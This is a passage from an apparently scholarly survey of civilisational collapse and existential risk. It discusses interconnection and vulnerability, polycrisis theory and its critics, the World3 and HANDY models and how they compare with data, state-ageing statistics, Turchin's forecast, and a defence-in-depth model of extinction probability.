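If people create the hazards, they might also choose not to. Cremer and Kemp accuse many existential risk researchers of technological determinism, the assumption that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. Their counterexample is weather warfare. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply routes. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such methods, and research into them seems to have dwindled. This is weak evidence about more powerful technologies, because rainmaking never gave an army a decisive advantage, and governments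 may be less willing to give up weapons that do.

### Amplification and vulnerability

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal. The accident did little direct damage, but the blocked canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Through amplification, a hazard can lead to a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. This can happen when a hazard pushes a system past a tipping point, when several hazards coincide and do more harm together than they would separately, or when one hazard sets off another. After a nuclear war, for example, more people might starve in the cooled climate than died in the explosions.

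Amplification begins only after a hazard strikes, but vulnerability exists beforehand, like dry wood before a forest fire. The researchers think humanity's vulnerability has been growing because of three trends, all visible in the food system.

The most familiar trend is growing interconnection. Food trade has grown greatly in recent decades, and air travel rose from 2 billion passengers a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Trade protects people against ordinary misfortune, since a country whose harvest fails can buy food from one whose harvest was good. The researchers borrow a thought experiment to show the drawback of this protection. A hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

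Suppose each loose ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a given year, and the tied row has a 0.1% chance. When the ladders are loose, about one falls each year, and the chance that all hundred fall in the same year is effectively zero. When they are tied together, the average loss drops to one ladder every ten years, but the whole row falls about once in a thousand years. For centuries, anyone who counts broken ladders will probably conclude that the rope is a great success.

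The world has also been losing diversity. The Cascade Institute's *Global systemic stresses report* (2025), a Canadian research centre's list of slow-building global problems, includes industrial food production because it depends on a few plant and animal species, intensive methods, national specialisation, long trade routes and corporate ownership. This concentration produces a lot of cheap food in normal years. But a new disease in one of the few staple grains would threaten a large share of the world's calories, and farmers would have fewer other crops and methods to turn to. Ecologists call the range of ways a system can react to a shock "response diversity", and they think systems draw on it to recover.

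Dependence on technology mainly affects how bad the worst case would be. High-yield crops, factory-made fertiliser and farm machinery greatly increased harvests during the twentieth century, and most people now rely on them to stay alive. As farmers adopt new methods, they lose the tools, seeds and skills they used before. A society that lost its fertiliser factories could not simply return to the farming of 1850, which fed a population only about a sixth the size of today's.

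These trends continue for much the same reason the hazards do. A company that closes its spare warehouse saves money immediately, but the extra risk falls on everyone who might later need its stock.

### Latent risk

Latent risk is risk that people create now but that becomes active only if the system later enters a certain state. Solar geoengineering is the usual example. If people spray reflective particles into the stratosphere for decades while greenhouse gases keep building up, the planet stays cool as long as the spraying continues. If a pandemic or an economic collapse then stops the spraying for long enough, the temperature rises very quickly, which climate scientists call a termination shock. Counting disasters would not reveal this danger until the spraying stopped.

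The gravest latent risks concern the aftermath of a global collapse. Without industrial farming, the population would shrink and might break up into isolated groups. An animal population that falls below a certain size can dwindle to extinction, often because too few animals remain to cooperate, long before inbreeding becomes a problem. If the same is true of people, a disaster could lead to human extinction even if it left the Earth habitable. This is speculative, and humanity's long survival is some evidence against it, because humans lived in small, scattered groups for most of the past 200,000 years. Unlike most people today, however, those groups knew how to live without industry.

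If latent risks are large, the survival formula is still correct, but the risk rate in the tenth century depends on what people did in the first, including things that did no harm at the time. The analyst then can't estimate the later rates without some model of the history that leads up to them.

### How slow problems become a fast crisis

The four-part framework is a guide to where risk comes from, and it leaves out most of the sequence of events. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, had already tried to describe that sequence. They argued that growing connection, falling diversity and the sheer scale of the economy compared with the Earth's resources make it more likely that several systems will fail at about the same time. They identified three causal patterns, which usually occur together:

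- In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds up slowly until it exceeds the system's capacity to cope, and the system then changes abruptly.
- "Simultaneous stresses" combine inside one system. Sometimes both are necessary, as when an outbreak of malaria needs both the parasite and the mosquito, so that removing either one prevents it. In other cases either stress would be enough alone, and removing one may achieve little.
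- In a "ramifying cascade", a failure at one point in a tightly linked network spreads to its neighbours and from them to places far away.

They found all three patterns in the food crisis of 2008. For years, good new farmland had been getting scarcer and extra fertiliser had been adding less to harvests, while a larger and richer population ate more meat. Energy demand was also rising as old oil fields declined. The food and energy systems affected each other because farms ran on oil and farmers could grow crops for biofuel instead of food. In the first half of 2008, oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150. Grain stocks were low, so a long drought in Australia had an unusually large effect. Then Brazil, India, Vietnam and others banned food exports, and many importing countries had little in reserve because they had trusted the world market to supply them. Average food prices had nearly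 doubled in about two years, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

The damping feedback also worked, but slowly. Farmers responded to the high prices, and food production in the main wheat and maize exporting countries rose by 25% to 30% the following year. But prices stayed higher than in the 1990s, and they passed the 2008 level again after Russia banned grain exports in 2010. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expected critics to call their framework too deterministic, since crises have often pushed people to innovate. They answered that nobody can be sure whether humanity's ability to solve its problems will keep up with their severity. The food crisis supports both sides, because the system was fragile enough to fail in many countries at once but recovered without any collapse. The case does not show how large a shock would have prevented the recovery.

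### Stresses, triggers and the crash of 2008

The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became fashionable after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The historian Tooze (2022) used it in *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* for shocks that interact so that the whole is worse than the sum of the parts. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a global polycrisis more strictly, as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects.

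In their basic model, a stress is a slow process, lasting years or decades, that weakens the damping feedbacks and so makes the valley shallower. A trigger is a fast event, lasting days or months, that pushes the ball. The system is in crisis when it has left its old valley, has not yet settled in another, and is seriously harming large numbers of people.

The financial crisis of 2008–09 fits the model well. The stresses built up over the preceding years. Banks turned mortgages and other debts into securities and sold them around the world to buyers who were too far from the original loans to judge the risk. Rating agencies gave top grades to very poor assets. Large institutions held the same securities and stakes in one another, so the failure of one would damage the rest. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Banks no longer knew what their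 partners' assets were worth and stopped dealing with them, world trade collapsed, and every major economic region began to shrink at the same time. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the largest commercial banks, cut interest rates sharply and injected enormous sums of money. The economy then settled into a new valley instead of returning to its old one, with weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates until the COVID-19 pandemic.

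The same crisis exposes a weakness in the model. Homer-Dixon worked on both papers, but in 2015 he and his colleagues suggested an earlier trigger. In June 2008 American petrol passed $4 a gallon, and more people who had bought houses far from their work began to default on their mortgages. On this account, expensive oil helped to start the cascade, and Lehman's collapse came later in it. Anyone who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know which account is right. With hindsight, an analyst can sort almost any disaster into stresses, a trigger and a crisis, so the categories predict little until somebody specifies in advance how to measure them.

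The distinction still helps explain what people overlook. Many of Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks are stresses, which grow so slowly that each generation sees the current level as normal, while the "sexy" ones resemble triggers. But a risk isn't serious just because people neglect it. Kuhlemann's main "unsexy" example was overpopulation, which looks less threatening now that most demographers expect the population to decline.

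Lawrence and colleagues then link several systems. The same stress can weaken two of them, as when an ageing population strains both health care and the economy. A crisis in one system can trigger a crisis in another. Two crises can also make each other worse. For example, economic turmoil can bring nationalist leaders to power, who then withdraw from trade and international cooperation and deepen the turmoil.

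Their definition of a crisis requires actual harm, so it excludes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This makes crises easier to measure, but a survival-focused analyst will see the omission of near misses as a serious gap, because a near miss with nuclear weapons may provide more information about existential risk than a dozen recessions.

### Critics of the polycrisis

The word "polycrisis" was widely used at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and critics soon attacked it. The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". Andreas Kluth, a columnist, argued that crises had always overlapped and that nobody needed a new concept for this. The economist Noah Smith thought its advocates exaggerated the links between the world's problems and overlooked the buffers that soften them. Daniel Drezner, who studies international relations, saw in it the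 old Malthusian fear that growing populations will exhaust their resources.

The Cascade Institute's *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* answers Ferguson. It argues that so many basic conditions have changed, including the balance between the energy reaching and leaving the Earth's surface, that the past is no longer a good guide. This argument weakens the case for synchronous failure, which rests largely on past crises. Lawrence and colleagues reply more carefully to Kluth's objection. They accept that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crash of 2008 were earlier polycrises, and claim only that today's degree of connection and environmental damage is new.

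They reject Drezner's label as a misrepresentation, but it fairly describes part of *Synchronous failure*, where scarce oil and farmland are near the start of the causal chain. Smith's objection is harder to answer. The loops that Lawrence and colleagues draw between the world's systems are all reinforcing, and in a model with no damping feedbacks, every large shock would keep growing. Such a model would miss the food system's recovery after 2008.

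In the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis*, advocates of the term agree with critics that people often use it vaguely. For *More than a buzzword* (2026), Louis Delannoy and other researchers asked fifty experts to sort statements about the polycrisis and found four ways of understanding it. All the experts agreed that it was more than a buzzword, but this is weak support, since the sample was not random and came mostly from richer countries. Lawrence and colleagues also admit that they left the threshold of harm somewhat ambiguous. Without a clear threshold, nobody can say when a polycrisis has begun or whether a prediction of one has failed.

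Other critics worry that this approach hides who is to blame. Farwa Sial, who writes about development, argued that talk of a polycrisis obscures the capitalist interests behind the world's troubles. The four-part framework's creators accept that a focus on "systems" can hide human agency and people's unequal responsibility. They answer that several levels of explanation can be true together. For example, a few companies extract most fossil fuel, they do so because it is highly profitable, and billions of people with limited choices buy the energy. The creators also say that their framework is not a complete causal model. It contains no quantities, so it can't show whether fragility accounts for most existential risk or hardly any.

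### Does interconnection raise the total risk?

Global connection and overlapping crises have not always risen together. In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) tracked climatic, ecological, geophysical, economic and technological shocks, as well as conflicts, in 175 countries between 1970 and 2019. Until about 2000, countries increasingly suffered different kinds of shock together. After that, according to the paper's abstract, the overlap levelled off or declined in every region, although a summary from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, describes a continued rise in Asia. Air travel, one measure of connection, doubled over the same two decades.

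Systems researchers can reply that a falling count of overlapping shocks is to be expected, since connections between systems make most failures rarer. The data also end just before COVID-19, and a count of overlapping shocks cannot show whether the worst possible case has become worse. But the theory needs to be tested some other way, because it fits both a rising count and a falling one.

Whether the rope does more harm than good also depends on the value of what might be lost. With the numbers above, it does harm on balance only if losing all hundred ladders at once is more than ten times as bad as losing a hundred one at a time. That probably isn't so for someone who can buy new ladders, but it might be for someone trapped on the roof. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction therefore has more reason than most to worry about the rope.

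Researchers cannot observe society for a thousand years to measure how often it collapses, so they use simulation models and smaller networks, such as banks and power grids, that fail often enough to study. If interconnection raises the risk of catastrophe, the more tightly linked networks should have fewer small failures but larger extreme ones. Finding that their extreme failures are no larger would weaken the case.

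Researchers can also directly measure the world's spare capacity before a catastrophe, using indicators such as grain reserves, idle farmland and the number of countries that could feed themselves without trade. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that earlier societies could often rebuild after a crisis because unaffected regions still had food, money and knowledge to send. Their claim implies that each new global shock should leave a smaller part of the world able to help.

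## Models of societal dynamics and their record against data

Most of the systems ideas described so far lack numbers, so they are hard to check against time series. Some researchers have therefore built models that track a society's population, food and resources year by year. They use these models to find out when a society stabilises, when it collapses, and which assumptions determine the outcome.

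### World3

The best-known model of this kind is World3, the program behind *The Limits to Growth*. Its creators used system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed from the theory of automatic control. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as people, farmland or factories. A flow, such as births or the wearing out of machines, changes a stock. At each step the computer works out

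new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

and then recalculates the flows from the new levels. Feedback arises because the flows depend on the stocks. For example, more factories produce more output, and people invest part of that output in further factories.

World3 has five linked sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) reports on a line-by-line reconstruction of the program, which has about 150 equations. Only 12 of them track stocks and 21 track flows. Bookkeeping constrains these, since the world's population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. The rest are auxiliary equations, which carry influences from one part of the model to another and can take almost any form. For instance, the modeller has to decide whether the effects of food, health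 care, pollution and crowding on life expectancy add up or multiply. Losing all health care removes one benefit if the effects add up, but cuts life expectancy to zero if they multiply. World3 multiplies them and then forces the result to lie between 20 and 80 years. The program contains more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them rough estimates.

The standard run covers the years 1900 to 2100 with no special assumptions. As easily reached resources run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting the rest, leaving less for farming, services and new factories. Output falls first, then food, then population. Doubling the initial resources only changes the cause of the collapse, because the extra industry produces enough pollution to ruin harvests and health.

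Economists objected that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else. Defenders reply that output still declines in the scenarios that assume very fast technical progress. This only partly meets the objection, because those scenarios assume a constant rate of progress rather than one that speeds up when scarcity makes it profitable.

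### Comparing World3 with later data

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. Herrington then counted how many variables each scenario matched most closely, including ties.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome in World3 | Times closest to the data |
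|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and new social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

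Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade, but that the data could not show whether a collapse would follow. Of the two scenarios closest to the data, only the second-closest includes a collapse. The two barely differ before 2020, so a few more years of data could change their ranking. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) and later updates, Turner had found that the standard run matched the data best.

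Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's constants to fit the past fifty years of data as closely as possible. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run, although the fit worsened for food and human welfare. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion rather than pollution causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

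Some of the new constants are hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than a century, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rises to 102%. Because the search allowed impossible values, the new constants may be compensating for errors elsewhere in the equations. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that the model holds only for the "rising edge", because a collapse would rearrange the social relationships that World3 treats as fixed. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who has long defended *The Limits to Growth*, had always called such models illustrations rather than predictions, but in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025) he began to take the recalibrated run more literally. The run's window for collapse opened nearly three years ago, and no global collapse has begun.

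### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A model that predicts a turning point can fit the data very well before that point and still be wrong about it. For example, two models might describe a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by about 3% a year. Growth never slows in the first model, but in the second it slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling of 100. After 50 years the models give 4.5 and 4.3, a difference of about 3%, but after 150 years they give 90 and 48. Herrington allowed for errors of up to 20% in the level of each variable, so 50 years of data of that quality could not distinguish the two models.

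The same problem affects the constants. Biologists who fit models to experiments call a constant weakly identifiable if many values fit the data almost equally well. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) note that such constants can undermine predictions beyond the data used for fitting. World3's total stock of resources is an example. Its value has little effect on the model's output while resources are plentiful, but it largely determines when and why the collapse comes. Nebel and colleagues got different sets of constants when they started their search from different values for this stock.

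Overshoot and collapse occurred in all these runs, which is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on one particular choice of constants. But every run used the same equations, and changing the constants cannot reveal whether those equations leave out something important, such as the effect of prices.

The fit is still some evidence for World3, since its projections could have been badly wrong by 2020 and were not. A better test would examine the mechanism. In the standard run, extracting resources takes a growing share of the world's industrial capital well before output falls, so researchers could measure that share now. If it stayed flat while growth slowed, the slowdown would have some other cause.

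### HANDY: four equations for a society

World3 is so large that it is hard to know which assumption produces which result. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) instead presents a small model based on a standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which wolves multiply when rabbits are plentiful and starve when they have eaten too many. In HANDY, people take the place of the wolves and nature that of the rabbits. The model adds stored wealth, which lets people consume more than nature supplies for a while, and divides society into commoners, who work, and elites, who produce nothing.

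Let C be the number of commoners, E the number of elites, N the stock of natural resources and W the stock of wealth, which includes food. Then

dC/dt = βC − α_C C

dE/dt = βE − α_E E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − fsC − fκsE

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which the quantity changes. In the first two equations, β is the birth rate, normally 3% a year for both classes, and α_C and α_E are the death rates.

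In the third equation, γN(λ − N) is nature's regrowth. It is slow when N is small, fastest when N is half its maximum, λ, and zero when N reaches λ. The term δCN is what the commoners extract, where δ measures how much each commoner takes. The same term is added in the fourth equation, because whatever the commoners take from nature becomes wealth.

The last two terms are consumption. Each commoner normally consumes a subsistence amount s per year, and each member of the elite consumes κ times as much. With the standard values, the factor f stays at 1 until stores drop below ten years' worth of everyone's normal consumption, then falls, reaching zero when they are empty. As f falls, the commoners' death rate rises from 1% to as much as 7% a year. Because the elites consume more, their death rate does not rise until κf falls below 1. If κ is 10, this happens when the commoners' consumption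 falls below a tenth of subsistence.

One of the published simulations of collapse has a society with no elites. It begins with 100 people and untouched nature, and each worker extracts resources at 5.5 times the rate that would support the largest stable population, which is 75,000. The population grows by about 2% a year. At around 27,000 people, extraction exceeds the fastest rate at which nature can regrow, and nature soon runs down to almost nothing. Solving the equations shows that the population then triples to more than 80,000 over about 55 years by living off a large store of wealth. When this runs low, famine begins, and the population eventually shrinks by 4% a year. At lower rates of extraction, the same society settles at a stable size or goes through repeated booms and busts.

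Motesharrei and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, but this is doubtful. Every term in the equation for nature (N) is multiplied by N, so N can approach zero but never reach it. Once few enough people remain, nature must start to grow back. A rough calculation suggests that a couple of hundred people would still be alive when it recovered, and the cycle would then begin again. The published runs advance a whole year at a time and use limited numerical precision, which probably explains why the tiny remnant of nature vanished. The irreversibility is the most important feature of the run for anyone interested in extinction, and it seems to result from how the run was computed rather than from the theory.

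### What HANDY leaves out

HANDY became famous for a different result, that inequality alone can destroy a society. Even while nature is healthy, a growing elite can consume so much that the commoners starve, leaving nobody to feed the elite. The equations make this outcome hard to avoid because when food is just scarce enough to stop the commoner population from growing, the elites still eat better and die at a lower rate. If both classes have the same birth rate, the elite population therefore keeps growing, and no equilibrium is possible for any κ above 1.

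Unlike elites in the HANDY model, real elites have some children who become poor. Naghmeh Akhavan and James Yorke showed in 2020 that letting part of the elite become commoners again sometimes prevents the collapse, and Shillor and Ali Kadhim supported this with simulations in *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model with Social Mobility* (2023). The original result is therefore better read as a much narrower claim about closed, privileged classes whose share of consumption never changes.

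The historical examples are also weak. Motesharrei and colleagues offer Easter Island as a possible case of full collapse, but recent work on the island's farming and on ancient DNA has contradicted the older account that its people destroyed their environment and then died off in huge numbers before Europeans arrived. In their 2014 paper, they also did not fit the model's constants to any real society. They presented HANDY as a tool for thought experiments, and its simplicity is an advantage in that role because readers can trace each result back to an assumption.

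*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, September 2026) presents a version of the model with a single class and a separate stock of resources that never regrow, such as oil. It also limits how much one person can extract, however rich nature is. If each person needs more than one person can ever extract from renewable sources, the society depends on its non-renewable stock and must die out when that is gone. A larger stock raises the peak population and delays the collapse, sometimes for so long that the society looks stable.

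Badoual and colleagues also tested late interventions. In one run, they cut the extraction of renewable resources by almost half when the society was already heading for extinction. Nature recovered, but people still consumed too much and died out, though more slowly. When the researchers cut consumption at the same moment, the population stabilised. Acting slightly later would have failed. In another test, the society later returned to its old habits and still survived, because by then it was much smaller. Permanent damage to nature's ability to regrow was far more dangerous, and in several runs it turned a recovery into extinction.

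These results describe an imaginary society in time units that do not correspond to years, so they cannot predict when a real society might collapse. *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two* (Karpovich, 2023) fits a larger successor of HANDY to data on population and energy use since 1700. With current policies, the fitted model may produce a population collapse by 2200. In the model, a combination of faster growth in renewable energy, lower inequality and voluntary family planning prevents this collapse. But the fitting data come almost entirely from a period of growth, so this projection has the same weakness as World3's.

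### A society of labourers and administrators

Neither World3 nor HANDY represents government. In 1988 the anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed that societies collapse because they respond to each new problem by adding officials, rules and specialists. These all require energy, and each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last.

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned this theory into an agent-based model, in which the computer follows many individual members of a society instead of totals. Their society has 400 members, joined at random by social ties. At first all of them are labourers. A labourer who is tied to at least one administrator becomes "coordinated" and works more productively, while administrators produce nothing. The energy produced in each time step is

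E = R(L + K^φ)

where L is the number of ordinary labourers, K is the number of coordinated ones, and φ is slightly more than 1. With φ at 1.05, 399 coordinated labourers produce as much as 538 ordinary ones.

R represents the shocks as a random number between 0 and 1, redrawn at each step. It is usually close to 1 and falls below 0.8 only about 3.5% of the time. If energy per member falls below the required level, here set at 1, the society makes one more labourer a permanent administrator, choosing whoever has the most ties among those already coordinated.

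The first few administrators raise output a lot because they coordinate many people. Later ones mostly reach labourers who already have an administrator, so each appointment removes a labourer and adds almost no output. Once about a quarter of the members are administrators, the remaining 300 or so labourers cannot meet the requirement even in a perfect year. The society then appoints another administrator at every step, which worsens the shortage, until no labourers remain.

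Schunck and colleagues then let every member switch roles at random with a small probability in each step, which they call exploration. If that probability is above 1 in 400, so that on average more than one member switches per step, the society usually survives for a very long time. Shocks create at most one administrator per step, so when nearly everyone is an administrator, random switching turns administrators back into labourers faster than shocks can create new ones, and the society can't get stuck in that state. Much lower rates can shorten the society's life, because almost everyone starts as a labourer and random switching at that stage mostly creates more administrators.

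In this model, a society "survives" as long as somebody is still working. With a switching probability of 2%, slightly more than half of its members end up in administration, and it produces about half the energy it needs for thousands of steps. In reality, people this short of energy would die, leave or revolt. The narrower lesson is that a society that adds offices in every crisis needs some way of removing them, and in this model even random removal prevents total failure. The model's assumption that nobody removes offices on purpose comes from Tainter, who found that deliberate simplification was rare in history. In another group's simulations, which tied the size of the ruling class to the available food, collapses became less common as societies grew more complex.

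### Mapping causes without numbers

When researchers do not know enough to write equations, they can draw a causal loop diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means the first affects the second. A plus sign on the arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point is a feedback loop. The loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and damping if it has an odd number.

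Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, used this method to map how climate change might lead to societal collapse through food shortages. They looked through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that examined data from 1990 onwards. No modern society has collapsed the way ancient ones did, so they searched for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration as substitutes. They drew a diagram for each study, with about 950 variables in all, and merged the diagrams into one map with 39 variables, 105 arrows and about 32,000 feedback loops.

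One route through the map starts with a drought that cuts harvests. Food prices rise, and poor people can no longer afford enough to eat. Some move elsewhere, straining food supplies and services there. Others are drawn into conflict, which disrupts farming and makes food scarcer still.

The thickness of each arrow shows how many studies examined the link, and its colour shows their methods. The map is therefore a good guide to what researchers have studied, but a thick arrow may stand for a weak effect that many studies examined. Where studies disagreed about a link, Richards and colleagues adopted the version with the most support. One of the 41 sources is the latest *Limits to Growth* book, so the map is not fully independent of World3.

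The diagram also has no magnitudes or delays, so it cannot show whether a damping loop, such as farmers planting more when prices rise, acts quickly enough to stop a reinforcing one. Turning such a diagram into a working model requires assigning a strength to each arrow. Boleslaw Szymanski and colleagues drew on expert judgements to do this for a network of global risks.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

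All these models are meant to explain collapse, so it makes sense to compare them with real collapses. If societies gradually use up their resources or accumulate administrators, old ones should be more likely to fail than young ones.

Luke Kemp compiled the Mortality of States dataset, which lists when premodern states began and ended. On average they lasted a little over three centuries, and the largest empires about half as long. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Kemp and colleagues applied survival analysis to 324 of these states. This method, also used in medicine, estimates what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. They found that this risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off.

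An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of a few dozen empires fitted a constant risk of collapse, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in the next decade than a young one. The two results can be reconciled, because a risk that rises for two centuries and then stays flat is constant for much of a long-lived empire's life, and a few dozen cases may be too few to reveal the early rise.

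The early rise might also come partly from gaps in the historical record. If 1,000 states all faced a constant 5% risk of ending in each decade, 50 would end in their first decade. Such short-lived states leave few traces, so historians might know of only ten of them. The dataset would then contain ten failures among 960 states, or about 1%, and the risk would seem to rise with age although it never changed. This could explain a rise over the first few decades fairly well, but it explains a rise that continues into the second century less convincingly, because historians rarely overlook a state that lasted 150 years.

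Even if the ageing is real, the curve does not show what causes it. Scheffer and colleagues mention environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that serve a small elite as possible causes. The curve is consistent with all of these, which are roughly the mechanisms in World3, HANDY and Tainter's theory.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, has tried to explain political breakdown with structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. When workers are plentiful, wages lag behind the rest of the economy, and ordinary people become poorer and angrier. The rich do well, and more people want elite positions than there are positions to fill. Some of the losers turn against the system and lead the discontented. Meanwhile the state runs into debt and loses the public's trust. Turchin combines these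 pressures in an index:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

The index multiplies its three factors, so workers' anger alone is not very dangerous while elites are united and the state is solvent. If all three factors double, the index rises eightfold.

In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin forecast that the following decade would bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant American wages, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He also noted that political violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020. In 2020, the year before a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast and counted it as a success. They found that demonstrations and riots had become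 more frequent in the United States and several western European countries during the 2010s, after decades of decline.

Turchin published the forecast in advance, named a period and places, and expected the existing trend to reverse. Few social theories have done even that. But he did not say how much unrest would count as success, and he took part in judging the result. The financial crisis of 2008 had already happened, so people with no theory of cycles might also have expected a turbulent decade. The theory did not include the pandemic or the murder of George Floyd by a police officer, which set off much of the unrest in 2020, although Turchin can reply that it predicts social stress, not the events that trigger unrest.

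How much the successful forecast supports the theory depends on how likely the result would have been if the theory were false. If the theory implied a 90% chance of rising unrest and an informed outsider would have given 45%, the success should double the odds that the theory is right, for example from 1:4 to 1:2. This is far from proof, and three earlier peaks are too few to establish a fifty-year cycle. Further forecasts would test the theory much better if researchers fixed the measure and threshold beforehand and named some countries as likely to stay calm.

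### From premodern states to a global society

The historical record supports one central claim of the complex-systems approach, that the size of a shock does not determine the size of the disaster. As Motesharrei and colleagues point out, the Minoans of Crete rebuilt their palaces more splendidly after earthquakes, and Rome defeated its neighbours for centuries before they overran it. These societies had withstood such hazards before, so something about the societies must have changed. Case studies alone cannot show how often this happens, because archaeologists pay more attention to a drought that preceded a collapse than to one that people got through. Datasets that include societies that survived are better suited to the question.

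Turning these findings into a probability for today's world is much harder. A state can end without a catastrophe, as when a conqueror replaces the rulers but most farmers carry on as before. Premodern states were also fairly isolated, so the old data don't reflect the protection or the dangers that come with global trade on the modern scale. These states also predate nuclear weapons, modern medicine and economies that run on fossil fuels.

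The ageing curve is also hard to apply to the global system, because nobody can say how old that system is. It might date from the first steamships, 1945 or the end of the Cold War, and each date puts it at a different point on the curve. Because there is only one global system, researchers also can't calculate a failure rate by comparing it with others.

When premodern states collapsed, other societies remained intact, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues credit such unaffected regions with much of the recovery after past crises. A global collapse would leave no prosperous regions outside it. The record of fallen states is therefore weak evidence of how survivors would fare, and researchers have had to study that question with simulations of collapse and recovery.

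## Models that combine the two approaches

A researcher can take a middle position between a list of threats and a full simulation of society. The researcher still calculates the probability of survival by multiplying the chances of getting through each period, but takes each period's risk rate from a model of how people prepare, spend and govern. Such models describe society in far less detail than World3 does, but they produce the probability of survival that a survival-focused analyst wants.

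### Three layers of defence

Harmful events with no precedent happen all the time, yet almost none of them could end the species. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain this by three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability of doing so is

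p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe in the period, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that such a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that such a catastrophe has a 20% chance of becoming global, and that a global one has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then 1 in 1,000. It would fall to 1 in 2,000 if safer laboratories halved the first chance, faster vaccines halved the second, or sealed refuges halved the third. Percentage points are a poor guide to these gains, because taking one point off the 5% chance cuts the overall chance by a fifth, while taking one point off the 20% chance cuts it by a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore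 advise asking how many times a budget could halve each chance.

For a large asteroid, g, the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, is close to 1, since an impact that causes any catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one. The budget should therefore go to deflecting asteroids and securing food, with nothing spent on keeping a catastrophe from becoming global. For most other hazards, each of the three layers offers some cheap improvements that soon run out, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

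The layers also separate routes to catastrophe that a single row in Ord's table combines. For example, a faulty warning system could set off a nuclear war, and people could starve in the cold that follows. Alternatively, a conventional war could escalate into a nuclear one that many people survive, but they never rebuild and a later disaster kills them. Better warning systems and food stocks would help against the first, while diplomacy and preserved technical knowledge would help more against the second.

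### When the layers depend on each other

The formula holds even if the layers are linked, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But an analyst who estimates each layer separately can easily get them wrong. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of failing in a well-governed world and a 35% chance in a badly governed one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each layer then has an average failure chance of 20%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 0.8% probability of extinction. The true probability is 2.1%, nearly three times as high. If prevention has failed, the world is probably the badly governed one, so the correct values are 31% for g and 34% for e.

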